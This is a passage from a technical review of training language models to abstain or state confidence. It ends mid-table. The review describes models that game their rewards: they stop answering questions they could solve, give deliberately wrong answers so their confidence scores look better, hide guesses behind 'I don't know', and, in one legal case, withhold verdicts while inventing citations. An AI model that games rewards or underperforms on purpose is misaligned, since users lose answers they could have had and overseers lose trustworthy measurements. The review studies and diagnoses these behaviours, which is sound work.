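Easier questions thus can't be the only reason Llama kept answering. This result doesn't refute the theory, because Che and colleagues claim only that collapse requires a loss from answering everything, not that such a loss is enough to cause it. Llama may also distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't better than the theory's four-number readout can.

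Llama would also have lost much less by answering everything, between 0.11 and 0.23 points per question compared with about 2.4 in Che and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, and Che and colleagues trained their full models without that rescaling.

Che and colleagues' mixture of questions would make a useful test at λ = 1. A model that answered everything would then lose only about 0.25 points per question, but it should still decline the hard questions and answer the easy ones. If the model again stopped answering the easy questions, the size of the penalty would not explain why Gao and colleagues' model kept answering. If it continued to answer them, developers would have a reason to prefer mild penalties during training.

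### When the grader rejects right answers

In one of Wei and colleagues' runs, TruthRL itself produced a model that abstained on almost every question. They kept the +1, 0, −1 reward but replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based program. The trained model was wrong on 3.6% of the questions, and its right-minus-wrong score was −3.6, so it gave almost no right answers and abstained on about 96%.

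Wei and colleagues attribute this to a less reliable training signal. Such a signal could lead a model to stop answering. Suppose a model is right half the time, so answering breaks even at λ = 1. If the grader accepts only three in five of its right answers, because the others are worded differently from the answer key, the model's measured accuracy drops to 30%. Each attempt now loses 0.4 points on average, just as it would if the questions had become harder.

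Such mistakes are common enough to matter. When Che and colleagues checked their grading program by hand, they found that it had rejected right answers in 5% to 13% of the responses to hard questions. Their conclusions held when they repeated the calculations with corrected figures. Wei and colleagues' run had much less room for error because the model started close to the break-even point.

The learning algorithm may not have failed in this run. If the rule-based program rejected enough right answers on every kind of question, abstaining everywhere was the best policy for the reward the model actually received. If the program still accepted most answers on some questions, the model should have kept answering those. Measuring accuracy on each question with the same program would distinguish these cases.

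### Legal answers without a verdict

A model can also stop answering when its reward doesn't penalize errors. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for the number of citations, density of legal language and response length. They then tested it on 320 questions from 16 yes-or-no legal tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a yes-or-no answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
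| Right, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Sahoo and Shenk conclude from the last row that the model could still do the task but had learned to avoid committing to answers. Overall accuracy did fall because answers were missing, but the rise in accuracy on answered questions, from 55.6% to 65.7%, is weak evidence that the model's ability was preserved or improved. The later figure comes from only about 35 answers, 23 of them correct. A model whose accuracy had stayed at 55.6% would do at least that well about 15% of the time. The questions it still answered may also have been easier.

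The cause also differs from that in the runs with a reliability penalty, where abstaining avoids the penalty for an error. Sahoo and Shenk's reward did not penalize errors or give credit for right answers, so there was no confidence threshold above which the model should answer. It rewarded long, lawyerly text whether or not the text reached a verdict.

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that withholding a verdict is the best response to any reward of this kind that doesn't penalize abstention. Yet a long text full of citations could also end with "yes" or "no" and score about as well on the three features. The reward allowed the model to leave out the verdict, but it is less clear why the model did so almost every time. Some responses might have run out of space before giving a verdict, since longer ones earned more.

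The result is also worse for a user than "I don't know". After training, 89.3% of the model's citations were implausible in form, and many resembled the names of real landmark cases. Low coverage came with more fabrication here, but with fewer false answers in the main runs by Gao and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Gao and colleagues' early collapse and Wei and colleagues' run with the rule-based grader show that models which refuse in their own words can also end up answering nothing. Che and colleagues' result is convincing because they forced the model to answer the questions it refused and repeated the run without the reward signal from hard questions. Neither of the other groups combined such a run with these two checks, so it is uncertain whether their models had stopped answering questions they could still solve, and what caused the refusals.

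Free text also makes it harder to tell answers from abstentions. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the model writes that a chicken population would probably increase after the local hawks disappear, but that it doesn't know the exact outcome. They count this as an abstention because they search for phrases such as "I don't know" before checking whether an answer is correct. A model can therefore avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by adding such a phrase to a guess, and some of the abstentions in their results may be hedged answers.

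The alternative, having a language model sort the responses into right, wrong and abstaining, was worse because training produced ambiguous responses. The grader could accept these as right if they contained the correct answer and as uncertain if they didn't. A model trained this way could score well on all three rates while giving users neither a clear answer nor a clear refusal.

### Larger models

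Wei and colleagues trained the largest model in these experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, with the +1, 0, −1 reward. On CRAG, this reduced its wrong answers from 26.4% to 17.3% and hardly changed its accuracy. But this run could not have tested the predicted collapse, because the untrained model was already right on 58.5% of the questions and would have gained points by answering everything.

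A penalty of 4.5 would change that. Even if the untrained 70-billion-parameter model were right on every question it declined, its accuracy would be 73.6%, below the 82% needed to break even. Training it at that penalty, and regularly checking its answers when it is forced to give them, would show whether a larger model learns to decline only the questions it is likely to get wrong.

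## How to tell withheld confidence from honest uncertainty

A developer who suspects one of these failures can examine the finished model's answers and stated confidence, along with the training logs. Each of the usual measurements misses at least one of the failures, so the developer needs several.

Models A, B and C from the first section, along with a new model E, show what each measurement detects. A states 0.3 confidence on every question, B states 0.6 on 400 questions and 0.1 on the other 600, and C always writes "Unknown" with confidence 0. E is B after it has learned to fail selectively. It answers as B does on the 400 questions where B states 0.6, but writes "Unknown" with confidence 0 on the other 600, so it gets 240 right in total.

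### Reliability diagrams and histograms

A reliability diagram plots each bin used to compute ECE as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In a healthy run the points lie near the diagonal and cover a wide range. B has a point at 0.1 and another at 0.6, A has a single point at 0.3, and C has a single point at the origin. All of these points are exactly on the diagonal, so the models differ only in how many points they have and where on the diagonal those points lie.

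The diagram also needs the number of answers in each bin, which Tan and colleagues print beside each point. Suppose a model states 0.3 confidence on 990 questions and a range of confidences on ten others. If the points for those ten happen to fall near the diagonal, a diagram without counts would make this model look as informative as one that doesn't withhold confidence.

ECE reduces the diagram to one number, which doesn't show where the points lie. A developer who chooses the model with the lowest ECE can therefore end up with one that gives no right answers. Among the models Tan and colleagues trained on BigMath, a set of mathematics questions, those that had stopped giving right answers had the lowest ECE, 0.005. Their RLCR model, which was right 67% of the time, had an ECE of 0.024.

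A histogram of stated confidence shows the counts directly, and A and C each have a single bar. A single bar isn't always a fault, because an honest model should give the same figure to questions that are equally hard for it. The test questions therefore need to vary in difficulty. A wide spread doesn't prove that confidence is informative either. If we shuffled B's confidence values among its questions, the histogram would stay the same, but both confidence groups would be right about 30% of the time. Separate histograms for right and wrong answers would show the difference. B gives 0.6 to 80% of its right answers and only 23% of its wrong ones, but the two histograms would have the same shape after shuffling.

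### Errors that cancel

Calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence, is the quickest check to compute. It detects model D's underconfidence but is zero for models A, B, C and E.

It can also be close to zero when errors in opposite directions cancel. This happens with Tan and colleagues' RLCR model on BigMath, where they graded each problem's difficulty by how often a different model solved it.

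| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy minus confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.8% | 69.2% | −0.024 | 0.024 |
| Easy | 95.3% | 86.1% | +0.092 | 0.092 |
| Medium | 74.8% | 71.6% | +0.032 | 0.051 |
| Hard | 31.2% | 50.5% | −0.193 | 0.193 |

Accuracy differs by 64 points between easy and hard questions, but average confidence differs by only 36. This is a mild form of A's defect. A model that can only partly tell how hard a question is will show this pattern even if it reports honestly, so the pattern isn't evidence that training rewarded a trick. But someone who asked this model only hard questions would see confidence 19 points above accuracy, despite the excellent overall ECE.

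### AUROC rewards deliberate failure

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. All of A's comparisons are ties, so it scores 0.5, while B scores 0.79. C has no right answers to compare, so its AUROC is undefined. Tan and colleagues omit AUROC when accuracy is below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

AUROC can mislead well before accuracy falls that low. E gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0 to 600 of its 760 wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.89. It now appears better than B at recognising its own errors, although it has given up 60 right answers. Tan and colleagues got a similar result on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of reading questions from which they had removed some of the documents. A model trained with the Log-1 reward had an AUROC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 0.75 and 41.7% for one trained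 with RLCR. Deliberate failures raise AUROC because it is easy to assign low confidence to an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a higher AUROC is an improvement only if accuracy hasn't fallen.

AUROC also ignores the size of the confidence values. If B divided all of them by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.79, but it would state a confidence of 0.06 on questions it gets right 60% of the time. AUROC depends on the mix of questions too. The RLCR model in the table above has an AUROC of 0.82 on all questions but only 0.68 to 0.72 within each difficulty group, so part of its score comes from telling easy questions from hard ones.

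### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the parts are

- reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)²
- resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − overall accuracy)²
- uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

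Reliability in this formula measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more between bins, which makes confidence more useful for choosing between answers.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| B with shuffled confidence | 0.06 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
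| D | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| E | 0 | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

The split identifies A by its zero resolution and D by its reliability error. C's perfect Brier score comes entirely from the uncertainty term. A language model, unlike a weather forecaster, can shrink that term by getting every answer wrong.

The same calculation explains the two HotpotQA-Modified runs. The Log-1 model has a Brier score of 0.042 and the RLCR model 0.204, a difference of 0.163 before rounding. Their uncertainty terms, which follow from their accuracies, are 0.086 and 0.243. So 0.157 of the improvement comes from the change in accuracy, and hardly any from better confidence. Resolution can mislead too, since selective failure raises it from 0.06 to 0.086 in E. A developer should therefore compare the three parts across runs only alongside accuracy.

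### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a user keeps only the answers with the highest confidence. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate of the kept answers against the share of all answers kept. A good curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate when every answer is kept.

| Share of answers kept | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% wrong | 40% wrong | 100% wrong | 40% wrong |
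| 70% | 70% wrong | 61% wrong | 100% wrong | 66% wrong |
| 100% | 70% wrong | 70% wrong | 100% wrong | 76% wrong |

A's curve is flat because its confidence gives no reason to keep one answer over another. E has a higher AUROC than B but no advantage on this curve, where it is no better at 40% and worse beyond that. A model gains nothing on the curve by failing on purpose, because an honest attempt with very low confidence would also be ranked last.

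The curve, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it has to be read together with a reliability diagram. Tan and colleagues note that a method that uses the area under this curve as a reward gives the model no particular reason to state its true chance of being right, because the area isn't a proper score.

A model that abstains without giving a numerical confidence has only one point on the plot. For example, the Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained with the +1, 0, −1 reward answers 46% of questions and gets 25% of those wrong. That point doesn't show how well it would have done on the most promising of the questions it declined.

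### What to plot during training

The simplest plot for a model that can abstain stacks the shares of right, wrong and abstained outputs at each training step. In a healthy run, abstentions mostly replace wrong answers. But in Gao and colleagues' plots for the +1, 0, −1 reward, the share of right answers shrinks early in training as abstention rises.

This plot can't detect A, whose accuracy doesn't change. It detects C only if the grader separates refusals from other wrong answers, because otherwise C's "Unknown" looks like a loss of ability. Tan and colleagues had two language models sort outputs into attempts, claims that there wasn't enough information to answer the question, and other refusals.

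The bands also don't show which questions changed. To find out, a developer can plot accuracy separately for easy, medium and hard questions and compare it with a run trained on correctness alone. Selective failure lowers accuracy most on hard questions. For example, Tan and colleagues' Brier-2 run on HotpotQA-Modified got 9.6% of hard questions right, compared with 21.0% for correctness alone, and 53.0% of easy ones, compared with 62.7%. The difficulty grades should come from something the trained model can't affect, such as another model's success rate or the number of missing documents.

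Mean reward belongs on the same plot as coverage, because during a collapse mean reward rises while coverage falls. A line at zero makes a collapse easier to notice, since a collapsing model's mean reward approaches zero from below, while a model that follows Chow's rule has a positive mean reward if any question clears the threshold.

Dividing the mean reward by coverage gives the average reward per answer, which is even more informative. In the simplified collapse described earlier, mean reward rose almost to zero, but each remaining answer still lost 0.4 points on average, so the model had learned nothing about which questions to answer. In a successful run, the reward per answer rises above zero. This average is noisy when answers are rare. For example, at a coverage of 0.02%, 10,000 sampled outputs contain about two answers.

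Another useful measure is the share of groups in which every output earns the same reward. This share approaches 100% in a collapse, but it can also be high in a model that always answers easy questions correctly and always declines hard ones, so the log should count all-correct, all-wrong and all-abstention groups separately. Some training programs discard identical groups and sample new ones, which removes the warning from the log. In those programs, the number of samples needed is the more useful measure. By Che and colleagues' formula, a model that answers one time in 1,000 and samples groups of eight would need about 125 times as many outputs per step.

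For models like A, the spread of stated confidence within each group matters more than the spread of rewards. If all eight outputs state 0.3, right and wrong answers still earn different rewards, but no output earns more than another by stating a different confidence for an answer of the same quality.

Gradient norms measure how strongly the reward and the KL anchor are changing the model. Che and colleagues computed a separate norm for each on a fixed batch of questions. Both norms fell to nearly zero in the smaller model's collapsed runs, while the larger model's reward gradient norm was 131 after its late recovery. A norm near zero doesn't by itself prove a collapse. A model that firmly answers everything above Chow's threshold and firmly declines the rest would also have a small gradient, because it has little left to learn.

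### The forced-answer test

None of these logs shows whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. To find out, the developer records which held-out questions the model declines, removes the option to abstain, samples several answers to each question and grades them.

Che and colleagues only had to set the symbol that began every output, but a model that refuses in its own words needs a follow-up prompt. When Tan and colleagues' program couldn't find an answer in an output, it prompted the model again and began the reply with "Final Answer:". The same method could elicit answers from a model that refuses, but their 64-token limit for mathematics leaves little room for working and would make a reasoning model look less able than it is.

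A higher threshold takes more samples to verify. If λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%. When a model answers a question correctly in eight out of eight samples, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of answering correctly is above 69%. It takes 15 out of 15 to show that the chance is above 82%. Che and colleagues took 256 samples per question, and at least 432 of their 500 easy questions cleared the threshold at every check in all three runs. This is stronger evidence than a high average accuracy, because a set of questions with a high average could still include many that the model was right to decline.

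If forced answers are right often enough to clear the threshold, the model is withholding answers it should give. If they are mostly wrong, the refusals may be justified, or training may have changed the answers themselves. A model like C, when told to answer, might write something else that is certain to be wrong, and months of refusing could also erode a skill the model once had. The test can't distinguish these possibilities from justified refusals, so the developer has to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint or with one trained on correctness alone.

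Gao and colleagues use a much lower bar during training, counting a question as solvable if at least one sampled answer is right. With eight samples, a question that the model gets right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing. This is reasonable for finding questions the model might learn to answer, but it doesn't show that the model should answer them now.

### Summary scores that favour silence

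Developers often combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score, and whether abstaining looks like an improvement can depend on which score they choose. The table shows two scores for Gao and colleagues' results on NaturalQuestions and for two artificial policies.

| Model or policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | 44.3 |
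| Llama, +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen, untrained | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen, +1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | +6.8 | 26.0 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse half, get the rest wrong | 0% | 50% | 50% | −50 | 25 |

Scoring models by right answers minus wrong answers ranks refusing every question above both untrained models. The untrained Llama would gain 16.6 points by never answering, because the score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If a wrong answer really does a user as much harm as a right answer does good, that user would be better off with no answers than with the untrained Llama's. The score is misleading only if a reader takes the gain as evidence that the model has learned to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

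Rely, the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, gives total refusal 0 and the untrained Llama 44.3, so it avoids this result. But it has a stranger defect. With T for the share of right answers and U for the share of abstentions, the formula given earlier simplifies to

Rely = T + U(1 − U).

The score is therefore accuracy plus a bonus that depends only on how often the model abstains. The bonus peaks at 25 points when U is one half, whether or not the model declined the right questions. A model that never gives a right answer can get all 25 points and outrank a model that answers every question and gets 20% right.

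When a model abstains on more than half of the questions, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" lowers its Rely score. The trained Qwen model abstains on 83 of every 100 questions and scores 26.0. If it answered 33 of those 83 wrongly instead, it would score 36.9. Its fall in Rely is therefore poor evidence that training made it less reliable, although the loss of right answers is a real drawback.

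For models that state a confidence, Tan and colleagues use accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average RLCR reward. On this measure, E scores 0.144, slightly below B's 0.15, and the HotpotQA-Modified runs score 0.21 for RLCR and 0.05 for Log-1. The measure thus avoids AUROC's mistake, but it still ranks total failure, at 0, above the untrained model, at −0.22, because that model was so often confidently wrong.

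A single score is easier to interpret next to the scores for refusing every question and for answering every question. On right minus wrong, the trained Qwen model scores +6.8, compared with 0 for refusing everything and −26.0 for the Qwen model that was trained on correctness alone and answers every question. The shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals should still be reported with the score, because readers may weigh errors differently.

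### When a model abstains because it knows little

It is debatable whether the Qwen model that abstains on 83% of questions is too cautious. It lost many right answers by abstaining, but the questions were hard for it, and at λ = 1 it should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below one half.

Gao and colleagues didn't report forced answers, but their other run allows an estimate of how accurate those answers would be. The Qwen model trained on correctness alone got 37.0% of all questions right. If the abstaining model did equally well when forced to answer, it would get 25.1 more questions right per 100 than the 11.9 it gets now, which is about 30% of the questions it declines. The same estimate for Llama is 40%. Both are below one half, which suggests that declining was right on average. But an average of 30% could still include many questions that the model has a 70% chance of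 getting right.

Sometimes the stated reason for refusing can be checked too. On the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified, Tan and colleagues removed both of the documents that contain the answer, so a model that says it lacks the information is telling the truth. A Qwen3-4B model trained on correctness alone still guesses 21% of these right, so refusing them all is truthful but loses some correct answers. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should report the missing information with full confidence or offer a guess with low confidence. On the easy questions, both documents were present, so refusals that claimed missing information were not honest uncertainty. A model trained on the logarithmic score alone still made that claim 84% of the time, according to one of the two graders, while the model trained on correctness got 67% of the easy questions right.

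A more general test combines forced answers, discrimination and Chow's threshold:

1. Force the model to answer every question in a varied held-out set, and grade the answers.
2. Sort the questions by a signal available without the answer key, such as stated confidence or the model's probability of answering, and compute the signal's AUROC.
3. In each group of questions with similar signals, compare forced accuracy with Chow's threshold. The share of all questions that fall in groups above the threshold is the coverage that the threshold allows.
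4. Compare this with the model's actual coverage, and check that the model answers the groups that are worth answering.

For model B at λ = 1, the allowed coverage is 40%. If B answered only 10% of questions, all from its better group, it would decline 300 questions worth 0.2 points each. At λ = 4.5, the allowed coverage is zero, so declining those questions would be correct.

The test includes discrimination because a model can only answer selectively if it can tell its questions apart. In Che and colleagues' simulations with two kinds of question, a model that can tell the two kinds apart perfectly does best at λ = 4.5 by answering 50% of the questions. The best coverage is 46.9% with a strong internal signal, 25.9% with a medium one, and 3.5% with a weak one. So a model that could answer half the questions well can still do best by answering very few of them if its signal is weak.

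This is also why the test groups questions by signal instead of judging each one separately. Damani and colleagues note that a model's written answer is either right or wrong, and only someone with limited information is uncertain about it. If a model gives the same answer to a question every time, its forced accuracy on that question is 0 or 1. To decline exactly the questions at 0, the model would have to know which of its answers are wrong.

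The result depends on which signal the developer uses. Suppose A gives the same answers as B. Sorting the questions by A's stated confidence gives one group with 30% accuracy, so the allowed coverage at λ = 1 is zero. Another signal might identify the 400 questions that A answers more accurately. In a real example from Damani and colleagues, a model trained on correctness alone had an AUROC of 0.50 on HotpotQA for its stated confidence, but 0.72 for the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. The model's probabilities carried information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not. If no signal does better than chance, honest uncertainty is the more plausible explanation, though a better signal might still be found.

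A trained classifier is weaker evidence than the model's own probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a classifier on the same model's outputs, and it reached 0.66. But that classifier was also a large language model, so it may have learned to recognize hard questions without using any information in the first model.

The test has other weak points. It assumes a forced answer is the model's best attempt, so it fails for a model like C, which may also give wrong answers deliberately when forced to answer. It measures only what the model can do now, so it doesn't address Gao and colleagues' objection that an abstaining model stops improving. If the grader rejects right answers, abstaining looks more justified than it is. Close to the threshold, the result hardly matters, because answering and abstaining have nearly the same expected score.

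### Signs of each behaviour

| Behaviour | Stated confidence | Training log | Forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative confidence (B) | Several well-filled points near the diagonal; AUROC well above 0.5 | Accuracy holds at every difficulty | Accuracy rises with confidence |
| Uniform confidence (A) | One bar; one point on the diagonal; AUROC 0.5; resolution 0 | Accuracy holds; confidence barely varies within groups | Accuracy may differ between questions given the same confidence |
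| Underconfidence (D) | Points above the diagonal; accuracy exceeds average confidence | Accuracy holds | Right more often than stated |
| Selective failure (E) | Large bar at 0; low ECE; AUROC may rise | Accuracy falls most on hard questions | Compare with an earlier checkpoint or a run trained on correctness |
| Total failure (C) | One point at the origin; AUROC undefined; Brier score near 0 | Accuracy near 0 at every difficulty; nearly all groups have identical rewards | May be useless; compare as for E |
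| Abstention collapse | Few or no answers to measure | Reward rises towards zero as coverage falls; reward per answer stays negative | Above Chow's threshold on many declined questions |
| Justified abstention | Answers given are right often enough to clear the threshold | Coverage levels off near what the threshold allows; reward per answer is positive if the model answers anything | Below the threshold in the groups it declines |

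## Which changes to training prevent the failure?

The fixes that researchers propose target different failures, so a developer may need more than one. Some remove the incentive for a model to answer wrongly on purpose, as models C and E do. Others try to stop a model from refusing questions it could answer.

### A larger reward for being right

RLCR removes the incentive to fail by adding a correctness reward to the Brier score. Tan and colleagues fix the correctness weight at 1 and require a Brier weight k of at most 1. Che and colleagues fix the Brier weight at 1 and require a correctness weight α above 1. Only the ratio of the weights affects the incentives, so k ≤ 1 is equivalent to α ≥ 1, and the two papers differ only about equal weights, which Tan and colleagues call safe.

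With honest confidence, a model that has a chance p of being right earns on average

αp − p(1 − p) = (α − 1)p + p²,

which changes with p at the rate (α − 1) + 2p. At α = 1 the reward is p², which passes Tan and colleagues' check. But the slope is 0 at p = 0, so a model that gets nothing right and states zero confidence has no gradient leading it out. This is Che and colleagues' concern. At α = 2 the slope there is 1.

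Equal weights prevented the failure in Tan and colleagues' experiments. At every difficulty, the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed within about two points of what it reached with a correctness reward alone. With a weight of k = 2, its accuracy on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics questions, fell from between 38% and 51% to almost zero. The same weight did no visible harm on BigMath, so a formula that rewards failure doesn't always produce it. Neither paper compares α = 1 with a larger α in otherwise identical runs.

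A larger weight on the correctness reward also can't do much for a model that has already collapsed. If the model never samples a right answer, it never receives that reward, however large it is.

The learning algorithm can also cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, a group has eight attempts, each with a 10% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.1, and one "Unknown" with confidence 0. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's average reward, the average advantage of "Unknown" is −0.009 at α = 1 and −0.098 at α = 2, so training discourages it at both weights, but much more strongly at α = 2. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the average advantage is about +1.0 at both weights. In the 43% of groups where all eight attempts fail, the division turns a reward difference of 0.01 into an advantage of 2.8. Tan and colleagues trained without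 this division, and Che and colleagues recommend dropping it because it can bias the confidence report. A developer who adopts a safe formula but keeps the division may still reward "Unknown" on hard questions.

### A confidence report on every question

Che and colleagues' main proposal is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward combines correctness with the Brier score. When people use the model, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold.

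This avoids the collapse because the training signal for the reported confidence stays strong when the report is far from the model's accuracy. The expected reward changes with the reported confidence c at the rate 2(p − c), where p is the probability that the answer is right. If the model reports 0 on a question it gets right 90% of the time, the slope is 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. By contrast, a model that has almost stopped answering gets almost no training signal to start again. A model that reports its confidence also keeps learning from its answers, since every output is either right or wrong.

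In Che and colleagues' simulations at λ = 4.5, models trained to report confidence answered almost as many questions as the best possible policy would. With a strong internal signal, they answered 44.2% of questions, compared with 46.9% under the best policy. With a weak signal, they answered 3.4%, compared with 3.5% under the best policy. Models trained with abstention as an action answered no questions in either case.

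The reward has to distinguish between confidence values below the threshold, even if the user never sees them. A developer might stop scoring these differences because only the comparison with the threshold matters in use, but this brings the problem back. When Che and colleagues made the score constant below a threshold of 0.75, the learned confidence fell to 0.7499 and stayed there. With a stronger anchor, it stopped above the threshold, and the model answered questions it should have declined.

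Che and colleagues then trained full language models with α = 2 on the mix of easy and hard questions that had made the abstaining models collapse.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, three runs | 47% → 78–81% | 43% → 69% | 0.22 |
| 7 billion parameters, one run | 42% → 98% | 94% at the end | 0.05 |

The most important result is that these models kept answering. The evidence about their confidence is weaker. The smaller model was right 68.5% of the time, and if it had always stated 0.685, its Brier score would have been 0.216. Always stating its own accuracy would have given the larger model 0.055. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, the reported confidence scored hardly better than a constant, and the fall in the smaller model's Brier score, from 0.27, came mostly from better answers. High coverage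 is desirable only on the easy questions. A model should decline most of the hard ones, but Che and colleagues don't report coverage for those separately.

The confidence scores came from a linear probe rather than from anything the models wrote. The probe, a simple formula applied to the network's internal state, calculated each score from the question before the model answered. Che and colleagues attribute the low initial coverage to this probe, because it rejected more than half of a set of questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model answers correctly over 90% of the time.

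Their guarantee is weaker when the model writes out its confidence. A written number is a sampled output, so the gradient towards a number shrinks when the model almost never writes it. Che and colleagues argue that this does little harm because language models start out overconfident, rarely with a confidence near zero. They also cite evidence that stated confidence tracks how committed a model is to an answer more closely than whether the answer is correct.

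Requiring an answer also doesn't guarantee a real attempt. Che and colleagues forced each output to begin with the symbol for answering, but a model can still write "Unknown" after that symbol, as model C would. The mandatory report therefore works only if the reward for correct answers is large enough to make honest attempts worthwhile.

### A reward for abstaining only when every attempt fails

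Gao and colleagues keep abstention in training but change when they reward it. Their method, KARL, samples eight outputs per question. If at least one is right, KARL treats the question as solvable and gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for an error or an abstention. If none is right, it gives +1 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The reward adapts to what the model can do at that point in training.

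Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use the new reward and half use a plain correctness reward. Under the correctness reward, a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect on training, because every output earns 0. This limits the early push towards abstention. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, so the model learns to abstain on questions it still gets wrong.

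The table compares results on NaturalQuestions with those for the fixed +1, 0, −1 reward.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | +26.0 |
| Llama, KARL's reward from the start | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | +22.0 |
| Llama, KARL without the second stage | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | +19.2 |
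| Qwen, fixed reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | +6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | +2.1 |

KARL did prevent the early collapse. Accuracy kept rising with batches of 64 questions, a size at which the fixed reward led to total abstention. When Gao and colleagues used KARL to train Llama only on questions that it initially got right about 10% of the time, the model still answered 61% of the test questions and got 43.0% of the full test set right.

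Whether KARL is better overall than the fixed reward depends on how harmful errors are. Per 100 questions, KARL gave Llama 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. It gave Qwen 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so there it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.75 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On the three other question-answering sets that Gao and colleagues tested, KARL scored higher for both models when wrong answers were subtracted from right ones.

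The new reward does little by itself. Without the first stage (third row), Llama's results are close to those with the fixed reward, so much of the gain comes from training the model with a correctness reward before it learns to abstain. But when the whole first stage used the correctness reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage couldn't restore abstention because the model never sampled an abstention to reward.

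KARL also lowers the confidence a model needs to answer, which may partly explain why it does better. In a group with seven attempts and one abstention, the abstention has a positive advantage only if all seven attempts fail. That happens 8% of the time when each attempt has a 30% chance of being right. The abstention's average advantage is negative once that chance exceeds about 22%, while the fixed reward favours abstaining up to 50%. If the model mostly abstains, KARL's cut-off also rises to 50%. The threshold therefore shifts with the model's behaviour, and the developer doesn't set it directly.

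A threshold of 22% corresponds to a fixed penalty of about 0.28 per error. Gao and colleagues compared KARL with a penalty of 1 but not with a milder one. Wei and colleagues found with TruthRL that lowering the reward for abstaining is enough to make a model answer more. A run with a mild fixed penalty would show how much KARL's adaptive reward adds.

KARL also needs training questions that are hard enough for the model. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Nearly every group of sampled answers contained a right one, so KARL almost never rewarded abstention.

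### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains correctness and calibration on separate parts of each output. In its method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The algorithm calculates one advantage from correctness and applies it only to the words before the marker. It calculates another from the confidence reward and applies it only to the words after the marker.

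This directly addresses model C. A deliberate failure may make the confidence easier to get right, but the answer's words receive no credit for that. The separation is incomplete because the same network produces both parts of the output, so an update to one can change the other. Reasoning about uncertainty also receives no credit when it improves the confidence estimate, whereas RLCR rewards the whole output and can reinforce that reasoning.

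Ma and colleagues justify the separation by arguing that accuracy and calibration can conflict. They define a model's confidence on a question as an average over its possible outputs, and assume that right outputs tend to carry more confidence than wrong ones. Making right outputs more likely then raises average confidence. They conclude that if the model is already overconfident, the gradient for accuracy points against the gradient for calibration.

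The derivation in the paper's main text lets confidence change but holds accuracy fixed. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 in its right outputs and 0.7 in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.80, which is 0.30 too high. If training raises accuracy to 0.60, average confidence rises to 0.82, and the gap shrinks to 0.22. This holds generally when training moves probability from wrong outputs to right ones in this way, because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its average can't rise by more than accuracy does. The conflict therefore disappears once accuracy can change, if calibration error means the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

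RLCR is a practical test because it trains both objectives together. Ma and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with each method and averaged accuracy over five sets of math problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
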